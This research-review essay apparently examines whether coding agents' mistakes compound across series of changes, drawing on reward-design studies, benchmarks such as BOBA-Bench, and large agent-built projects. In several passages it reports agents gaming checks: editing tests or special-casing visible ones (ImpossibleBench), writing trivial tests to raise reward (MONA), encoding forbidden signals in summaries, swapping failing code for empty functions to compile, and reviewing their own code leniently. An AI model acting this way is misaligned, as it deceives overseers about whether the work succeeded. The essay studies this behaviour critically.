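The full reward was 20% for correct formatting, 30% for passing tests and 50% for quality. The researchers trained three small models on 200 short Python problems, with and without the quality score. In 159 blind comparisons of programs written by Qwen 2.5 3B, human judges preferred the version trained for quality 78.6% of the time. That model's test pass rate also rose from 57% to 69%. The pass rate barely changed for Llama 3.2 3B and fell from 31% to 22% for OLMo 2 1B, the smallest model.

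The weights in this reward could explain a fall like OLMo's. A program that fails every test but has no detected faults scores 0.2 + 0.5 = 0.70, while one that passes every test but has a single medium-severity fault, with a weight of 2.5, scores 0.64. *A Study of Reinforcement Learning Reward for Code Generation* (2026) warns more generally that when a reward combines test results with measures of format, style or similarity, the easier measures can dominate, so the total rises while correctness hardly changes.

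Cosine, a company that sells coding agents, says it trained its model Lumen Outpost to write code that is easier to maintain. Cosine's *Training Against Slop* (2026) lists penalties for needless complexity, duplication, unused code and departures from a project's conventions, along with rewards for small patches and for reusing existing code. It reports that Lumen Outpost scored 5.6 percentage points higher on a benchmark called Slop-Bench than Kimi K2.6, the model Cosine started from. That is a relative gain of about 28%, which implies that the score rose from roughly 20% to 26%. These are the vendor's own results, and they don't include a comparison with the same training without the quality rewards, so those rewards may not have caused the whole gain.

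Rewards for small patches could even make the shop's problem worse. The quick rule at the checkout is a much smaller patch than a redesign that touches the basket, invoices and order history. Cosine's penalty for duplication would count against the second and third copies of the rule, but by then the agent would already have chosen the design. The KwaiKAT Team also favoured small patches when selecting examples for its model to imitate. Composer 2's reward falls as an attempt uses more text and tool calls, so it would also penalise the redesign. These incentives make sense for everyday fixes, where unnecessary edits are a common nuisance, but they all measure the size of the present change without measuring how much work the next one will take.

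Nobody has shown that these measures predict how the next change will go. In the regression by Patel and colleagues, complexity and length had no clear effect on whether later changes succeeded. Robeyns and Aitchison didn't test later changes. The experiment by Chapados and colleagues showed that it's easy to lower measured complexity by splitting functions, so a model could learn to write code that scores well on these measures but is no easier to extend.

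### Could something else explain the behaviour?

Before reinforcement learning, a model trains on large amounts of human-written text and code, including discussions of design and projects whose developers reorganised their code. It should already know something about preparing for future changes. In the benchmark by Zhu and colleagues, which checks both behaviour and structure, the average setup passed 36.2% of tasks and the best passed 57.1%, so the best agents could often find a suitable design, but not reliably. Rewarding one task at a time could have weakened a habit that models learned from people, or failed to strengthen one that was never reliable.

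Agents wrote cleaner code when Orlanski and colleagues asked for it, so missing instructions explain part of the behaviour. But the code still mostly got worse from one request to the next. This could be because the reward taught the model to prefer quick patches, or because the model doesn't know which future changes to prepare for.

Starting each task in a fresh session could also produce this behaviour, because an agent that doesn't remember why it chose a design is less able to revise it, however its developers trained it. But the agents in SWE-STEPS kept the whole conversation and still did worse on their own code, so forgetting probably isn't the whole explanation.

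Training on single tasks can also improve longer work. Mehta and colleagues trained Kimi K2.7 Code on 1,700 separate tasks, then tested it on six benchmarks. Its score rose from 31.0% to 43.4% on DeepSWE, where solutions average 668 added lines. On SWE-Marathon, which involves building complete systems that could take an expert up to 400 hours, it completed five of 20 tasks, up from one. Chance could account for a rise that small, but the improvement across all the benchmarks was statistically significant. The researchers have a commercial interest in the result because they work for Surge AI, which sells training data and built the tasks.

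They also compared attempts at the same tasks before and after training. The original model had dropped requirements, tested only the cases its code already handled, broken existing behaviour without detecting it, or relied on unchecked assumptions. The trained model avoided these mistakes on the tasks it newly solved. All four mistakes would leave faults in the code that the next change starts from. Single-task reward can therefore reduce inherited test failures, even though it doesn't reward designs that are easier to extend. SWE-Marathon doesn't test whether agents can produce such designs, because the agent receives the whole goal at the start.

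### Has anyone trained agents on linked changes?

The closest published comparison is *WEAVE* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026), which combined related pull requests from real projects into larger tasks, 3,200 for training and 300 for testing. It trained two Qwen3.5 models to imitate recorded attempts at either the combined tasks or separate pull requests from the same projects, with matched amounts of training text. After training on the combined tasks, the smaller model solved 3.0 percentage points more of the combined test tasks than after training on separate pull requests, and the larger model solved 3.7 points more. Their scores on SWE-bench Verified, which has only single tasks, were also higher, by 3.6 and 2.8 points respectively.

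Next, they used reinforcement learning with a reward that takes dependencies into account. Half of it comes from a measure called Graph Credit, which limits the credit for each part of a task to the credit for the parts it depends on:

credit for a part = the lower of its own test score and the lowest credit among the parts it depends on.

In the shop, the sales report depends on orders having a currency. If the report passes all its tests but the currency code passes only half, the report gets 0.5 credit instead of 1. The two parts then average 0.5, whereas their test scores alone would average 0.75. Agents trained with this reward solved 2.0 and 2.6 points more tasks than agents rewarded only for the share of tests passed.

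*WEAVE* shows that training on related changes can help, but it doesn't test whether rewarding one task at a time teaches agents to ignore later costs. The agent reads one combined description, starts from one version of the code and submits one patch, so it never has to build on its own finished work when a new request arrives. The comparison with separate pull requests also used imitation, and the reinforcement learning experiment only compared rewards for the combined tasks. Training on related changes doesn't always help. Li, Xu and colleagues also tried daVinci-Agency, a set of training examples built from chains of pull requests, and found no consistent improvement.

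Other experiments reward work that spans several sessions. *Mosaic* (2026) trains agents that use more than one session per task, and adjusts the reward for how many sessions each attempt used, rather than using the simpler method of applying the final result equally to every session. This improved accuracy by up to 10.1% in relative terms and reduced the average number of sessions from 3.17 to 2.35. Cursor did something similar with Composer 2, which summarises its progress when its context window fills up. The final reward also applies to the summaries, so training discourages ones that omit something the model needs later. These methods credit early work for its later effects, but only within a single task.

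*When Requirements Interact* (2026) also uses single tasks, but the requirements within each task depend on each other. After reinforcement learning on 4,670 such tasks, one model's average number of rounds of editing and testing per attempt rose from 2.96 to 4.90, and another's rose from 3.48 to 4.34. Both also wrote at least three times as much reasoning. More checking could help in a series of changes too, but the experiment doesn't show that the models learned to anticipate requests they hadn't seen.

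A direct test would need more than two groups, because training on a series of changes differs from training on single changes in two ways. The model practises on its own earlier code, and its reward depends on how its choices affect later changes. A third group could practise on its own earlier code but be rewarded only for the current change. If it improved as much as the group with the series reward, the benefit would come from that practice and not from learning to consider later changes.

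*Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026) provides a suitable test for agents after training. It contains 69 series of 5 to 15 dependent requests, each a multi-hour job that starts from the agent's own earlier code. The best of nine leading models had a solve rate of only 18.5%, and 38 of the series were not solved by any model, which leaves plenty of room for training to show an effect.

### The risk of rewarding a whole series

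Rewarding later results can also teach an agent to make its future work look successful. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this with a Gemini 1.5 Flash model that solved programming problems in two steps. It first wrote tests, which a language model scored for correctness but not for how much of the problem they covered. It then wrote a program and was rewarded for passing its own tests.

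With ordinary reinforcement learning, the reward for the program also reinforced the choice of tests. The model learned to write correct but trivial tests that even a poor program could pass. Its measured reward rose, but its programs did badly on better tests that the researchers had held back. When the researchers rewarded each step only for its own result, the measured reward was lower but the programs were better. The set-up was artificial because the researchers had told the model to act as a bad programmer, so that training had something to improve.

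An agent might also write weak tests early in a series of changes if those tests help decide whether its later changes succeed. Hidden tests written by people would prevent this, but perhaps not other tricks. For example, an agent might make its code accept almost any input without raising an error, so that later tests rarely crash.

MONA (myopic optimization with non-myopic approval) is a compromise. Training considers only the current step, but the reward includes an overseer's estimate of how useful that step will be later:

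reward = immediate result + approval.

In the shop example, a reviewer might add 0.20 to the reward for the redesign because it stores a currency with every order. The redesign would then have an expected reward of 1.05, compared with 0.95 for the patch, even though the agent would get no credit for the later changes. Rewards for code quality are a crude version of this approval. A reviewer who knows the project could do better, for instance by recognising that a shop selling in France will probably want sales reports in two currencies.

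The approval has to come from the overseer's judgement, not from watching what happens next. Farquhar and colleagues showed why, using a model that rewrote loan applications to remove the applicant's nationality and then decided whether to lend. In the artificial data, nationality predicted the right answer perfectly, so using it raised the reward. Under ordinary training, the model learned to hint at nationality through the tone of its summaries, describing the same finances more negatively for some applicants. MONA prevented this when a language model judged the summaries. But when approval was based on the score of a loan decision made by a fixed copy of the model, the model being trained hinted at nationality again.

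That finding is a problem for what seems the most direct way to reward maintainable code, which is to let a second agent attempt some later changes and reward the first agent if the second succeeds. The first agent might learn to write code that is easier to extend, or it might learn to exploit the second agent's habits or gaps in the later tests. How serious this is depends on how well those tests measure what users want. Farquhar and colleagues recommend MONA mainly where measured outcomes are unreliable, and in early 2025 they thought existing systems probably didn't need it.

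MONA also can't prevent cheating within a single step, such as writing a program that recognises the expected tests and returns stored answers. It relies on the overseer's foresight, so a model gets no extra reward for a design whose later benefits the overseer doesn't foresee.

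## What happens in real software projects?

Agents have translated several very large programs into different programming languages, and companies now use the results. They have done worse at writing large new programs. Studies of open-source projects disagree about whether agents' code lasts as long as people's, and the findings depend heavily on how researchers measure this. None of this evidence directly shows whether errors compound, because people usually choose the agents' tasks, review the changes and fix many of the faults.

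### Four large projects written mostly by agents

The two largest projects are ports, in which agents rewrite an existing program in another programming language and try to keep its behaviour the same. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes porting Bun, a popular tool for running JavaScript programs, from Zig to Rust. *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* (Toub, 2026) describes a similar port of the harness behind GitHub's Copilot agents.

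The other two are new programs. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how Carlini had agents write a compiler, which turns C programs into instructions a computer can run. The Agentic AI Foundation describes an experiment in which HumanLayer, Dex Horthy's company, let agents build a codebase with little supervision.

| Project | Size | Time | Cost | Supervision | What the agents could check their work against | Outcome |
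|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bun port | 535,000 lines of Zig | 11 days | About $165,000 | One engineer monitored the agents | The old program and its tests | In use, with 19 known regressions, all fixed |
| GitHub Copilot port | Over 800,000 lines of Rust | 14.5 weeks | About $120,000, plus three weeks of one engineer's time | One main engineer, with colleagues reviewing | The old program and automated tests | In use |
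| C compiler | 100,000 lines | 2 weeks | Just under $20,000 | Nobody directed the agents, but Carlini kept improving the tests | Existing compiler tests and another compiler | Compiles Linux, but changes often broke earlier features |
| HumanLayer's codebase | 30,000 to 40,000 lines | 3 to 4 months | Not published | Light | No finished program | Abandoned |

Bun's developers had written its tests in TypeScript, so the same tests could check both the Zig and Rust versions. The Linux test suite had about 60,000 tests, containing nearly 1.4 million individual checks. Sumner merged the port only when every test passed on all six platforms, with none deleted or skipped.

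The agents still needed supervision. When Sumner asked them to get the code to compile, they swapped functions that contained errors for empty ones. The code would then have compiled, but much of the program would have been missing. Sumner noticed and changed the instructions.

The tests also missed some faults. By July 2026, eight weeks after the merge, Sumner knew of 19 regressions from the port. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. In one case, the Zig program registered a file for reloading inside an internal check that runs in every version. The equivalent check in Rust runs only in the debugging version, so the file was registered for developers but never for users.

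In another regression, a fault passed from one stage of the port to later ones, much as faults pass between agents in SWE-Residual. An early stage set a size to 64 as a placeholder, with a comment saying that a later stage would fill in the real value, but none did. The placeholder cut the number of long file names that Bun could store from 8.4 million to about 270,000, and some real projects exceeded that limit.

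GitHub's engineers replaced their program one component at a time and shipped 135 new versions during the work (Engineer's Codex, 2026, *The Codebase Rewrite is Back*). Faults in one component could therefore show up in use before the agents had ported the rest. Toub drove most of the work and estimates that it would once have taken a team a year or two. *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (InfoQ, 2026) reports 128 pull requests, which would average more than 6,000 lines each if they contained all the new code. Colleagues reviewed the work, but no human read all 800,000 lines (Jovanović, 2026, *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration*).

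### How has the Bun port held up?

Bun's Rust version has done well so far. Claude Code has run on it since 17 June 2026, and Sumner reports that Claude Code now starts 10% faster on Linux and that hardly anyone noticed the switch. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, confirmed the switch by finding the names of 563 Rust files in a copy of Claude Code. The Rust version also fixes 128 bugs that remained in the last Zig release. One of them leaked about 3 megabytes of memory every time Bun packaged a project. In one test, after 2,000 rounds of packaging, the Zig version was using 6.7 gigabytes of memory and the Rust version 0.6.

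Since the merge, Bun's team has completed 11 rounds of security review. The team also fuzzes the parts of Bun that read code and data files, which means feeding them random inputs. After 100 billion runs, fuzzing had led to about 15 pull requests.

This record covers only two months, and most users still used the Zig version during that time. Willison noted in July that the Rust version was available outside Claude Code only as a preview. Anthropic owns Bun and employs Sumner, who used an unreleased Claude model for much of the port, so the company has an interest in the port's success.

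Sumner also took on technical debt deliberately in the port. He had the agents translate the Zig code closely, file by file, and put off turning the result into good Rust. About 4% of the code is in sections marked "unsafe", where the Rust compiler can't rule out memory errors. Sumner says the codebase feels very similar to the old one, which should help the team maintain it, but he gives no figures on whether changes now take more or less time. Those figures would be the best evidence of whether the agents left the program easier or harder to change.

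### What went wrong in the new programs?

Carlini's compiler was a bigger test of agents' own designs. Sixteen agents running Claude Opus 4.6 worked in parallel over nearly 2,000 sessions. Each session started with no memory of the others and had only the files to go on, including progress notes that the agents kept for each other. The compiler eventually passed 99% of most standard test suites for C compilers, and it can compile Linux.

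Near the end, the agents began to break existing features often when they added new ones. Carlini responded by adding stricter automatic checks on each change. Carlini also tried hard to remove the compiler's remaining limitations but did not fully succeed, and thought the program had nearly reached the limits of the model's abilities.

It isn't clear how much of the breakage continued after the stricter checks. They can keep a bad change out of the codebase, but the agent must still find a change that breaks nothing. A program that has become hard to extend may therefore show few regressions but stop improving.

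Compounding errors could explain the breakage, but the last tasks may also have been the hardest. One was to produce code for an early stage of starting Linux on ordinary PCs, which has to fit into 32 kilobytes. The agents' version took up more than 60 kilobytes, so the finished compiler uses GCC, an established compiler, for that step. A fresh agent with a clean codebase might have failed at this too.

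The agents also wrote new versions of existing functions so often that Carlini assigned one agent to merge the duplicates. Carlini, who works at Anthropic, considers the code reasonable but far below what an expert would write. According to Willison, the compiler specialist Chris Lattner reviewed the code and was generally impressed. So the breakage doesn't seem to have come from an obviously hopeless design.

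HumanLayer's codebase ended up worse, though it was a third of the size. The team left questionable code in place to see whether the agents could recover from it. Over three or four months, the program grew into what Horthy calls an "insanely complicated state machine", with four processes exchanging messages in several ways. The company then archived the whole codebase.

Horthy attributes this to agents imitating the existing code, so that one bad decision becomes the pattern for the next. In the fault-counting model described earlier, this would be a high value of c, the rate at which existing faults lead to new ones. But HumanLayer has published no measurements of this effect, and it sells tools for supervising agents. We also can't learn much from the experiment about teams that clean up bad code when they see it.

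Buntz (2026), in *Cursor is using AI to build the next Cursor*, reports that agents at Cursor, which makes a coding tool, wrote over a million lines of a new web browser, most of them in about a week. The browser could display Google's home page, though with many bugs, and it relied on parts of existing projects such as the browser engine Servo. Gregory Terzian, who helps maintain Servo, called the code "a tangle of spaghetti" and thought its design could never support a real browser engine. Terzian favours using AI to build one, but with people involved at every level.

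### Why did the ports do better?

A port starts with a finished program, so an agent that is unsure what the code should do can look at the old version. Engineer's Codex argues that this makes rewrites especially suitable for agents, but that agents miss the old program's hidden behaviour. Bun's regressions fit that description. A new product has no such reference, and its developers often discover what it should do only by trying things out.

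Smaller ports have used the reference even more strictly. Willison quotes a developer who used hundreds of small prompts to direct agents in moving part of a JavaScript engine from C++ to Rust. The two versions had to produce byte-for-byte identical output. The port took two weeks, came to about 25,000 lines, and caused no known regressions. Danjou moved a command-line tool from Python to Rust one command at a time, over more than forty pull requests.

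The C compiler falls somewhere in between. It was a new program, but C compilers have a well-defined job, and the agents could compare theirs with GCC. For example, when Linux failed to start, Carlini's test program compiled most of it with GCC and the rest with the agents' compiler. This showed which files had the problem.

Agents also don't have to make most of the design decisions in a port. People designed Bun's architecture, and Sumner told the agents to keep it. In SlopCodeBench, agents choose the design themselves and then have to build on it when new requests arrive. A port also involves little guessing about the future, because the whole goal is known from the start. It is closer to one very long task than to a series of changes, so a successful port doesn't show that agents could keep the same program sound through a year of new requirements.

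These projects differ in too many other ways to show that the finished program made the difference. The ports had an experienced engineer in charge, while HumanLayer deliberately supervised its agents lightly. The Bun project used a stronger model than the compiler project did. GitHub and Anthropic also sell agents, so they have more reason to publish a success than a failure.

### Does agents' code last as long as people's?

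Researchers can look beyond individual cases by tracking large numbers of merged changes. One approach is to record how long each line added by a pull request lasts before somebody edits or deletes it. If agents' code were full of mistakes, one might expect people to replace it sooner.

Studies comparing how long agents' and people's code lasts have reached conflicting results. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) describes one by Popescu and colleagues in which people's lines lasted longer than those of every agent tested. Another, by Xia and Miller, found no significant difference in how soon people's and agents' lines changed. A third, by Kraishan, found that some agents' code changed less often than people's.

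To find out why, Rahman and colleagues analysed one set of data in 88 ways. It contained 854,139 lines from 2,802 merged pull requests in 215 open-source projects. They varied nine choices, such as whether to count each line or each pull request once, whether a change in spacing counts as an edit, and whether to compare agents and people only within the same project.

Code written by agents that a developer supervises, mostly GitHub Copilot, tended to last longer than code written by people. The choices changed the size of this difference but almost never its direction.

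For Devin, an agent that works on its own, the result depended on how the researchers analyzed the data. When they compared code across projects and treated every line as independent, 15 of 22 analyses showed people changing Devin's code sooner than human code. But lines in the same project often change together. A developer who deletes a folder containing 5,000 lines has made one decision, and counting each line as separate evidence makes the result look far more certain than it is. After the researchers accounted for this, only 3 of the 22 analyses still showed a difference, no more than when they shuffled the labels at random. Comparisons within the same project showed no difference in any analysis.

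They also repeated five published designs on their own data, and in each case could change the result by altering a single choice. The earlier disagreement may therefore have come as much from the methods as from the agents.

How long code lasts is a poor measure of its quality, even if it is measured perfectly. In the invented shop, the refund code went unchanged for months even though it could pay customers in the wrong currency. Developers may also leave bad code alone because they are afraid to touch it, or replace good code to extend a feature that has become popular.

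### Who fixes agents' mistakes?

Counting only the changes that fix a fault would be more informative. Xia and Miller found that, at any given moment, lines written by agents were 49% more likely to be fixed in this way than lines written by people. But Rahman and colleagues found that this result depends on how researchers decide which changes are fixes.

A common way to classify why code was changed is to search the description of each change for words such as "fix". Rahman and colleagues measured how well this method agrees with people's judgements using kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The keyword method scored 0.38, while three language models scored between 0.69 and 0.72, which is about how well two people agree with each other. Only the keyword method suggested that people changed Devin's code for different reasons than human code.

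Studies also disagree about who fixes agents' code. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues followed agents' pull requests in 218 projects for 30 days and found that most follow-up fixes came from the same agent. Sawada and colleagues found that people did about 83% of the later work on files that agents had created. Both could be right, because the first study counted fixes soon after a merge and the second counted every later change to a file. A developer might well ask an agent to correct a fault in its new code, then extend the file themselves months later.

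In Rahman and colleagues' data, people made most of the changes to agent-written code by every counting method the researchers used. When an agent did change such code, it was nearly always the agent that had written it. So in most of these projects, an agent's next change would seldom start from code that only agents had touched, whereas in the benchmarks it does.

### How much agent code do people accept?

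People also discard a lot of agents' code before it reaches the project. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) covers almost 18,000 sessions in which developers worked with coding agents on more than 700 public codebases. The developers chose to record their sessions, so they may not be typical.

About 59% of the code that agents wrote ended up in a commit. Users deleted or did not commit about 30%, and agents replaced most of the rest themselves, often because a user had objected. Users kept 65% of the code that agents did not replace. Users corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure in 46% of their messages, and interrupted it in a further 4.5% of turns.

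Even so, a language model rated 87.5% of the sessions as at least half successful. But the developers reached those results by steering the agent and throwing away part of its work, which evaluators don't do in most benchmarks.

In sessions where the agent wrote more than 99% of the committed code, developers kept 65% of the code, a larger share than in other sessions. Baumann and colleagues point out that the code may have been better or that developers may have checked it less carefully. An automatic security scan found 3.8 times as many new vulnerabilities per line in these commits as in code that people wrote themselves, so weaker checking is plausibly part of the explanation. These sessions also grew from under 20% of the total in February 2026 to over 50% in recent months. Developers may therefore be catching a smaller share of agents' mistakes than before.

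These everyday sessions were also much cheaper than the large projects. When the agent wrote nearly everything, the median cost was $2.71 per 100 committed lines, compared with about $20 for the compiler, about $21 per 100 lines of finished Rust for the Bun port, and about $15 for GitHub's port. The large projects involved harder code, and some spent heavily on repeated testing and review, so their results are a poor guide to what agents produce on an ordinary budget.

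In METR's study, maintainers would have rejected about half of the agent patches that passed SWE-bench's tests, which gives a sense of what would get through if tests were the only check. However, they also rejected some human patches that their projects had already accepted. The agents used models from 2024 and 2025, and current models would probably do better.

In ordinary use, the agent can revise its work after a reviewer objects. Microsoft published ten months of results from dotnet/runtime, a codebase of 14 million lines at the core of its .NET platform. Maintainers gave GitHub's Copilot agent 878 tasks there. By March 2026 they had merged 535 of the resulting pull requests and closed 253, a success rate of 68%, compared with 87% for Microsoft's own developers.

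Maintainers reverted (undid) 3 of the 535 merged changes, or 0.6%, compared with 0.8% of changes from other sources. With so few cases, the agent's true revert rate could plausibly be between about 0.1% and 1.6%. Counting reverts also leaves out most faults, because developers usually fix a mistake with a new change instead of reverting the old one.

Microsoft warns against comparing these figures directly, because its maintainers tended to give the agent small, well-defined tasks and keep the harder ones for themselves. One exception was a request to use a Windows component for a hashing function. The agent mixed together special cases for different platforms, and reviewers needed several rounds of feedback to get it to separate them. The reviewers closed the pull request after more than 20 commits. Without a reviewer, the first version might have gone into the codebase, and later changes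 would have had to work around it.

### Why can't field data easily show compounding?

Careful reviewers can make a poor agent look like a good one. Suppose one agent breaks a working system in 2.5% of its changes and nobody reviews them. A second agent breaks it in 10% of its changes, but reviewers stop three-quarters of the bad ones, so 2.5% still get through. If each later change has a 20% chance of repairing a broken system, the repair model predicts that 89% of systems will be working in the long run for both agents. Without the reviewers, the second agent's share would fall to 67%. Only the first agent is fit to work alone, but the two can't be distinguished using data on merged code.

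Improvements in models and in how people use them can also hide compounding. At Microsoft, the agent's success rate rose from 42% in the first month, when it had only 24 tasks, to around 71% in early 2026. Better models could have contributed, and Microsoft's maintainers also learned which tasks to assign and how to describe them. If agents' earlier changes had made the codebase slightly harder to work on, these improvements could easily have outweighed the effect. The effect may also have been small, since the agent made only 11% of the merged changes.

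Human code for comparison is also becoming harder to find. The Microsoft post reports the impression that most of the team's pull requests now involve significant use of AI, even when a person submits them. Studies that label code by who opened the pull request will count much of this AI-assisted code as human work. If agents' code does cause problems later, some of those problems will be counted in the human group, making the difference between the groups look smaller.

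Finally, the worst cases may be missing from the data. A team whose codebase becomes unmanageable may go back to writing code by hand, or abandon the project, as HumanLayer did. Pull requests then stop arriving, and a researcher who samples active projects a year later won't find that project.

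## What slows or stops the build-up of errors?

In the repair model, the share of working systems settles at b/(a + b), where a is the chance that a change breaks a working system and b is the chance that a change repairs a broken one. A remedy can lower a, or raise b by revealing faults sooner or making them easier to undo. The remedy with the best evidence is a reliable outside check after every change. Voting among several attempts works very well, but only on a narrow class of tasks. The evidence for rollback, refactoring and written records is weaker, because most of the experiments don't measure whether the next change goes better.

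### Tiny steps and voting

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes MAKER, a system that solved the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks without making an error. In this puzzle, the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. A model that makes one error in a thousand moves would have almost no chance of completing them all without a mistake.

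MAKER calls the model separately for every move. Each call includes the strategy, the current position and the previous move, but not the rest of the history. The model replies with the next move and the resulting position. MAKER repeats the call for each move several times and takes a vote among the replies.

The simplest vote is a majority of three. If each attempt is right 90% of the time and the errors are independent, the chance that at least two of the three are right is

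0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 0.729 + 0.243 = 0.972.

The error rate drops from 10% to 2.8%, and the chance of getting ten steps in a row right rises from 35% to 75%.

MAKER uses a stricter rule and keeps asking until one answer is k votes ahead of every other. If p is the chance that one attempt is right, and all the wrong attempts give the same answer (the worst case), the right answer wins with probability

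pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ).

With an error rate of one in a thousand, the chance of completing all 1,048,575 moves would be about 35% for k = 2 and 99.9% for k = 3. MAKER used k = 3 with GPT-4.1 mini, a small and cheap model. The required lead, k, grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so a much longer task would need only slightly more votes per step. Each move takes at least three calls, which adds up to more than three million for the whole task.

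The method depends on small steps with answers that a program can compare. If each call had to produce ten moves, each with 90% accuracy, only 35% of the answers would be entirely right, and the wrong ones would differ in many ways. Every prompt also included the strategy, so the model never had to work out what the steps should be. Few coding requests meet these conditions, because nobody has a list of the right steps in advance and two correct programs rarely match line for line. Meyerson and colleagues have begun to let agents divide up the task themselves, with promising early results on multiplying large numbers.

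Voting also fails when the attempts share a mistake. If a model gives the same wrong answer 60% of the time, that answer wins a majority vote of three attempts 65% of the time, and adding more votes makes it more likely to win. Even in the Towers of Hanoi, some moves were much harder than others for no obvious reason, and one took 18 rounds. Meyerson and colleagues reduced the problem by discarding badly formatted answers and those over 750 tokens, because about 10% of the very long answers were wrong.

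Shared failures are common in software. Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, gave ten models 280 series of 20 requests each, drawn from the histories of 140 Python projects. In about 45 of the series (16%), all ten models failed on their first attempt. If their failures had been independent, all ten would have failed on fewer than one series. The models may have failed at different points, so they didn't necessarily make the same mistakes. But voting can't select a correct program if none of the ten models has written one.

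### Letting agents run the earlier tests

In BOBA-Bench, as in several earlier benchmarks, the agent starts each request in a fresh session, working on its own code, and can't see the tests. Agents completed about 95% of requests when their code had passed every test so far. They completed 20 requests in a row without an error in 39% of attempts, close to the 36% that the pⁿ formula gives. However, the final code passed every test in 51% of attempts, because agents sometimes repaired earlier faults.

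Cuadron and Gupta also let agents see and run the tests of earlier requests. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 then completed the next request 4 to 5 percentage points more often. That is a large gain, because they had failed only about 5% to 7% of these requests with the tests hidden. If a success rate of 95% rose to 99% and stayed there, the chance of completing 20 requests without an error would rise from 36% to 82%.

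The experiment covered only one request at a time, so that last figure is an extrapolation. The visible tests also revealed names and conventions that the next request's hidden tests relied on, which may account for part of the gain. A third model, GLM-5.2, did worse with visible tests, but a technical fault affected its runs, and the researchers don't count the result as evidence for or against visible tests.

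Pan and colleagues recommend that teams keep the tests from every earlier task and run them all after each change. They didn't test this advice, but it follows from their finding that agents had no measurable disadvantage when their own code passed those tests.

Running every test can take too long in a large project. *TDAD* (Alonso, Yovine and Braberman, 2026) instead gives the agent a list of the tests that changes to each file are most likely to affect. On 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a small model, Qwen3-Coder 30B, broke 6.1% of the existing tests without help and 1.8% with the list. When told to write tests first but given no list, it broke 9.9%.

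These differences come almost entirely from five tasks that the researchers single out as severe. The table shows the results with and without them.

| | No help | Told to write tests first | Told to write tests first, with the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved | 31 | 31 | 29 |
| Tasks with no patch submitted | 14 | 25 | 26 |
| Patches that broke at least one test | 26 of 86 | 25 of 75 | 25 of 74 |
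| Old tests broken | 562 | 799 | 155 |
| Old tests broken, without the five tasks | 156 | 112 | 143 |

With the list, the agent submitted no patch for four of the five tasks, so it couldn't break anything in those four. The list may have prevented some disasters, but a typical patch was no safer. The experiment doesn't show that writing tests first does harm.

### Who should be allowed to change the tests?

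An agent that can see the tests may change them or write code only to pass them. *Truthgate* (2026) describes ImpossibleBench, a set of coding tasks with tests that no legitimate solution can pass. Frontier models often passed them, for example by editing the tests or changing how the program compares two values. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) records similar behaviour in other software tasks, such as changing the expected outputs or writing code specifically for the examples in the visible tests.

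Keeping a copy of the tests where the agent can't edit it would prevent the tampering. Some tests must still be hidden to catch code that fits only the visible ones. An agent can also do well on the visible tests without obvious cheating. *SpecBench* (2026) studies programs of up to 110,000 lines and traces the gap between test scores and real success to features that agents built in isolation.

Locking the tests creates another problem, because requirements change. For 65% of the requests in BOBA-Bench, at least one test from an earlier request no longer applied. An agent that had to keep every old test passing would have to refuse the new request or find a workaround. Someone has to decide which old tests to retire, and an agent allowed to do so could also retire a test that had caught a real mistake.

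### Can agents check their own work?

Agents usually write their own tests before they submit a change. Cuadron and Gupta found that these tests barely reduced the chance of a missed mistake. In a separate experiment, four models wrote tests from the description of a request, without seeing any solution. Between 44% and 70% of these sets of tests rejected the developers' correct code. Some of these sets may reflect a reasonable reading of an unclear request, but a project that accumulated such tests would get many false alarms.

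Asking another model to review the code didn't work much better. Each of the ten models reviewed 2,180 finished changes, half of them correct, and could write and run tests to check them. Overall, they judged 53% of the changes correctly. Claude Opus 5.5 was the best reviewer, but it still accepted 77% of the faulty changes. GPT-6 Astra rejected 60% of the faulty changes and 58% of the correct ones, so its verdict barely depended on whether a change was correct. The three GPT models were also much more lenient with their own code than with other models' code.

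Anthropic advises developers of long-running agents to use a separate evaluator, because it's easier to make an evaluator sceptical than to make an agent critical of its own work. This advice is based on practical experience, not a controlled experiment. GPT-6 Astra's reviews suggest that a reviewer has to be able to tell good work from bad as well as be sceptical. A reviewer with instructions written for one project might do better than the general reviewers in BOBA-Bench.

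### What a single warning can do

Cuadron and Gupta then supplied the missing check. Whenever the agent's work on a request failed the hidden tests, they told the agent only that verification had failed and gave it one chance to fix the problem. The average share of series that ended with every test passing rose from 51% to 59%. The gain ranged from 1 to 22 percentage points, and for three of the ten models it could have been due to chance.

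The warning raised b, the repair rate. Without it, agents happened to repair an average of 18% of newly failing tests during the next request, compared with 41% when they were warned. If each change had a 5% chance of breaking a working system, then under the repair model 78% of systems would be working in the long run at the lower rate and 89% at the higher one. After repairing a fault, an agent did as well on the next request as if the fault had never existed.

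Giving models more information about their failures helped more than giving them more attempts. GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 repaired about 30% of their failures after one warning that didn't name the failing tests, and 54% to 59% after eight. One warning that named the tests worked about as well as three that didn't.

The repairs also added 47 to 294 model calls per series, compared with a typical total of 182 to 739, and the share of series in which the agent broke a working test at some point rose by 3 to 9 percentage points. Wrongly rejecting one in ten correct changes lowered the completion rate by at most 2 percentage points, but rejecting half of the correct changes cancelled most of the benefit.

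The warnings came from hidden tests, which an ordinary user doesn't have. Cuadron and Gupta argue that anyone who tries the program can notice that something is wrong. A user would notice a checkout that crashes, but the shop's owner would have had no reason to try a refund for a customer who had moved abroad.

### Going back to an earlier version

Once someone has found a fault, the agent can repair it or return to a version from before it appeared. Going back could help a lot, since the agents that Li and colleagues tested did much better from a clean start than from another agent's faulty attempt. However, none of those agents chose to start over.

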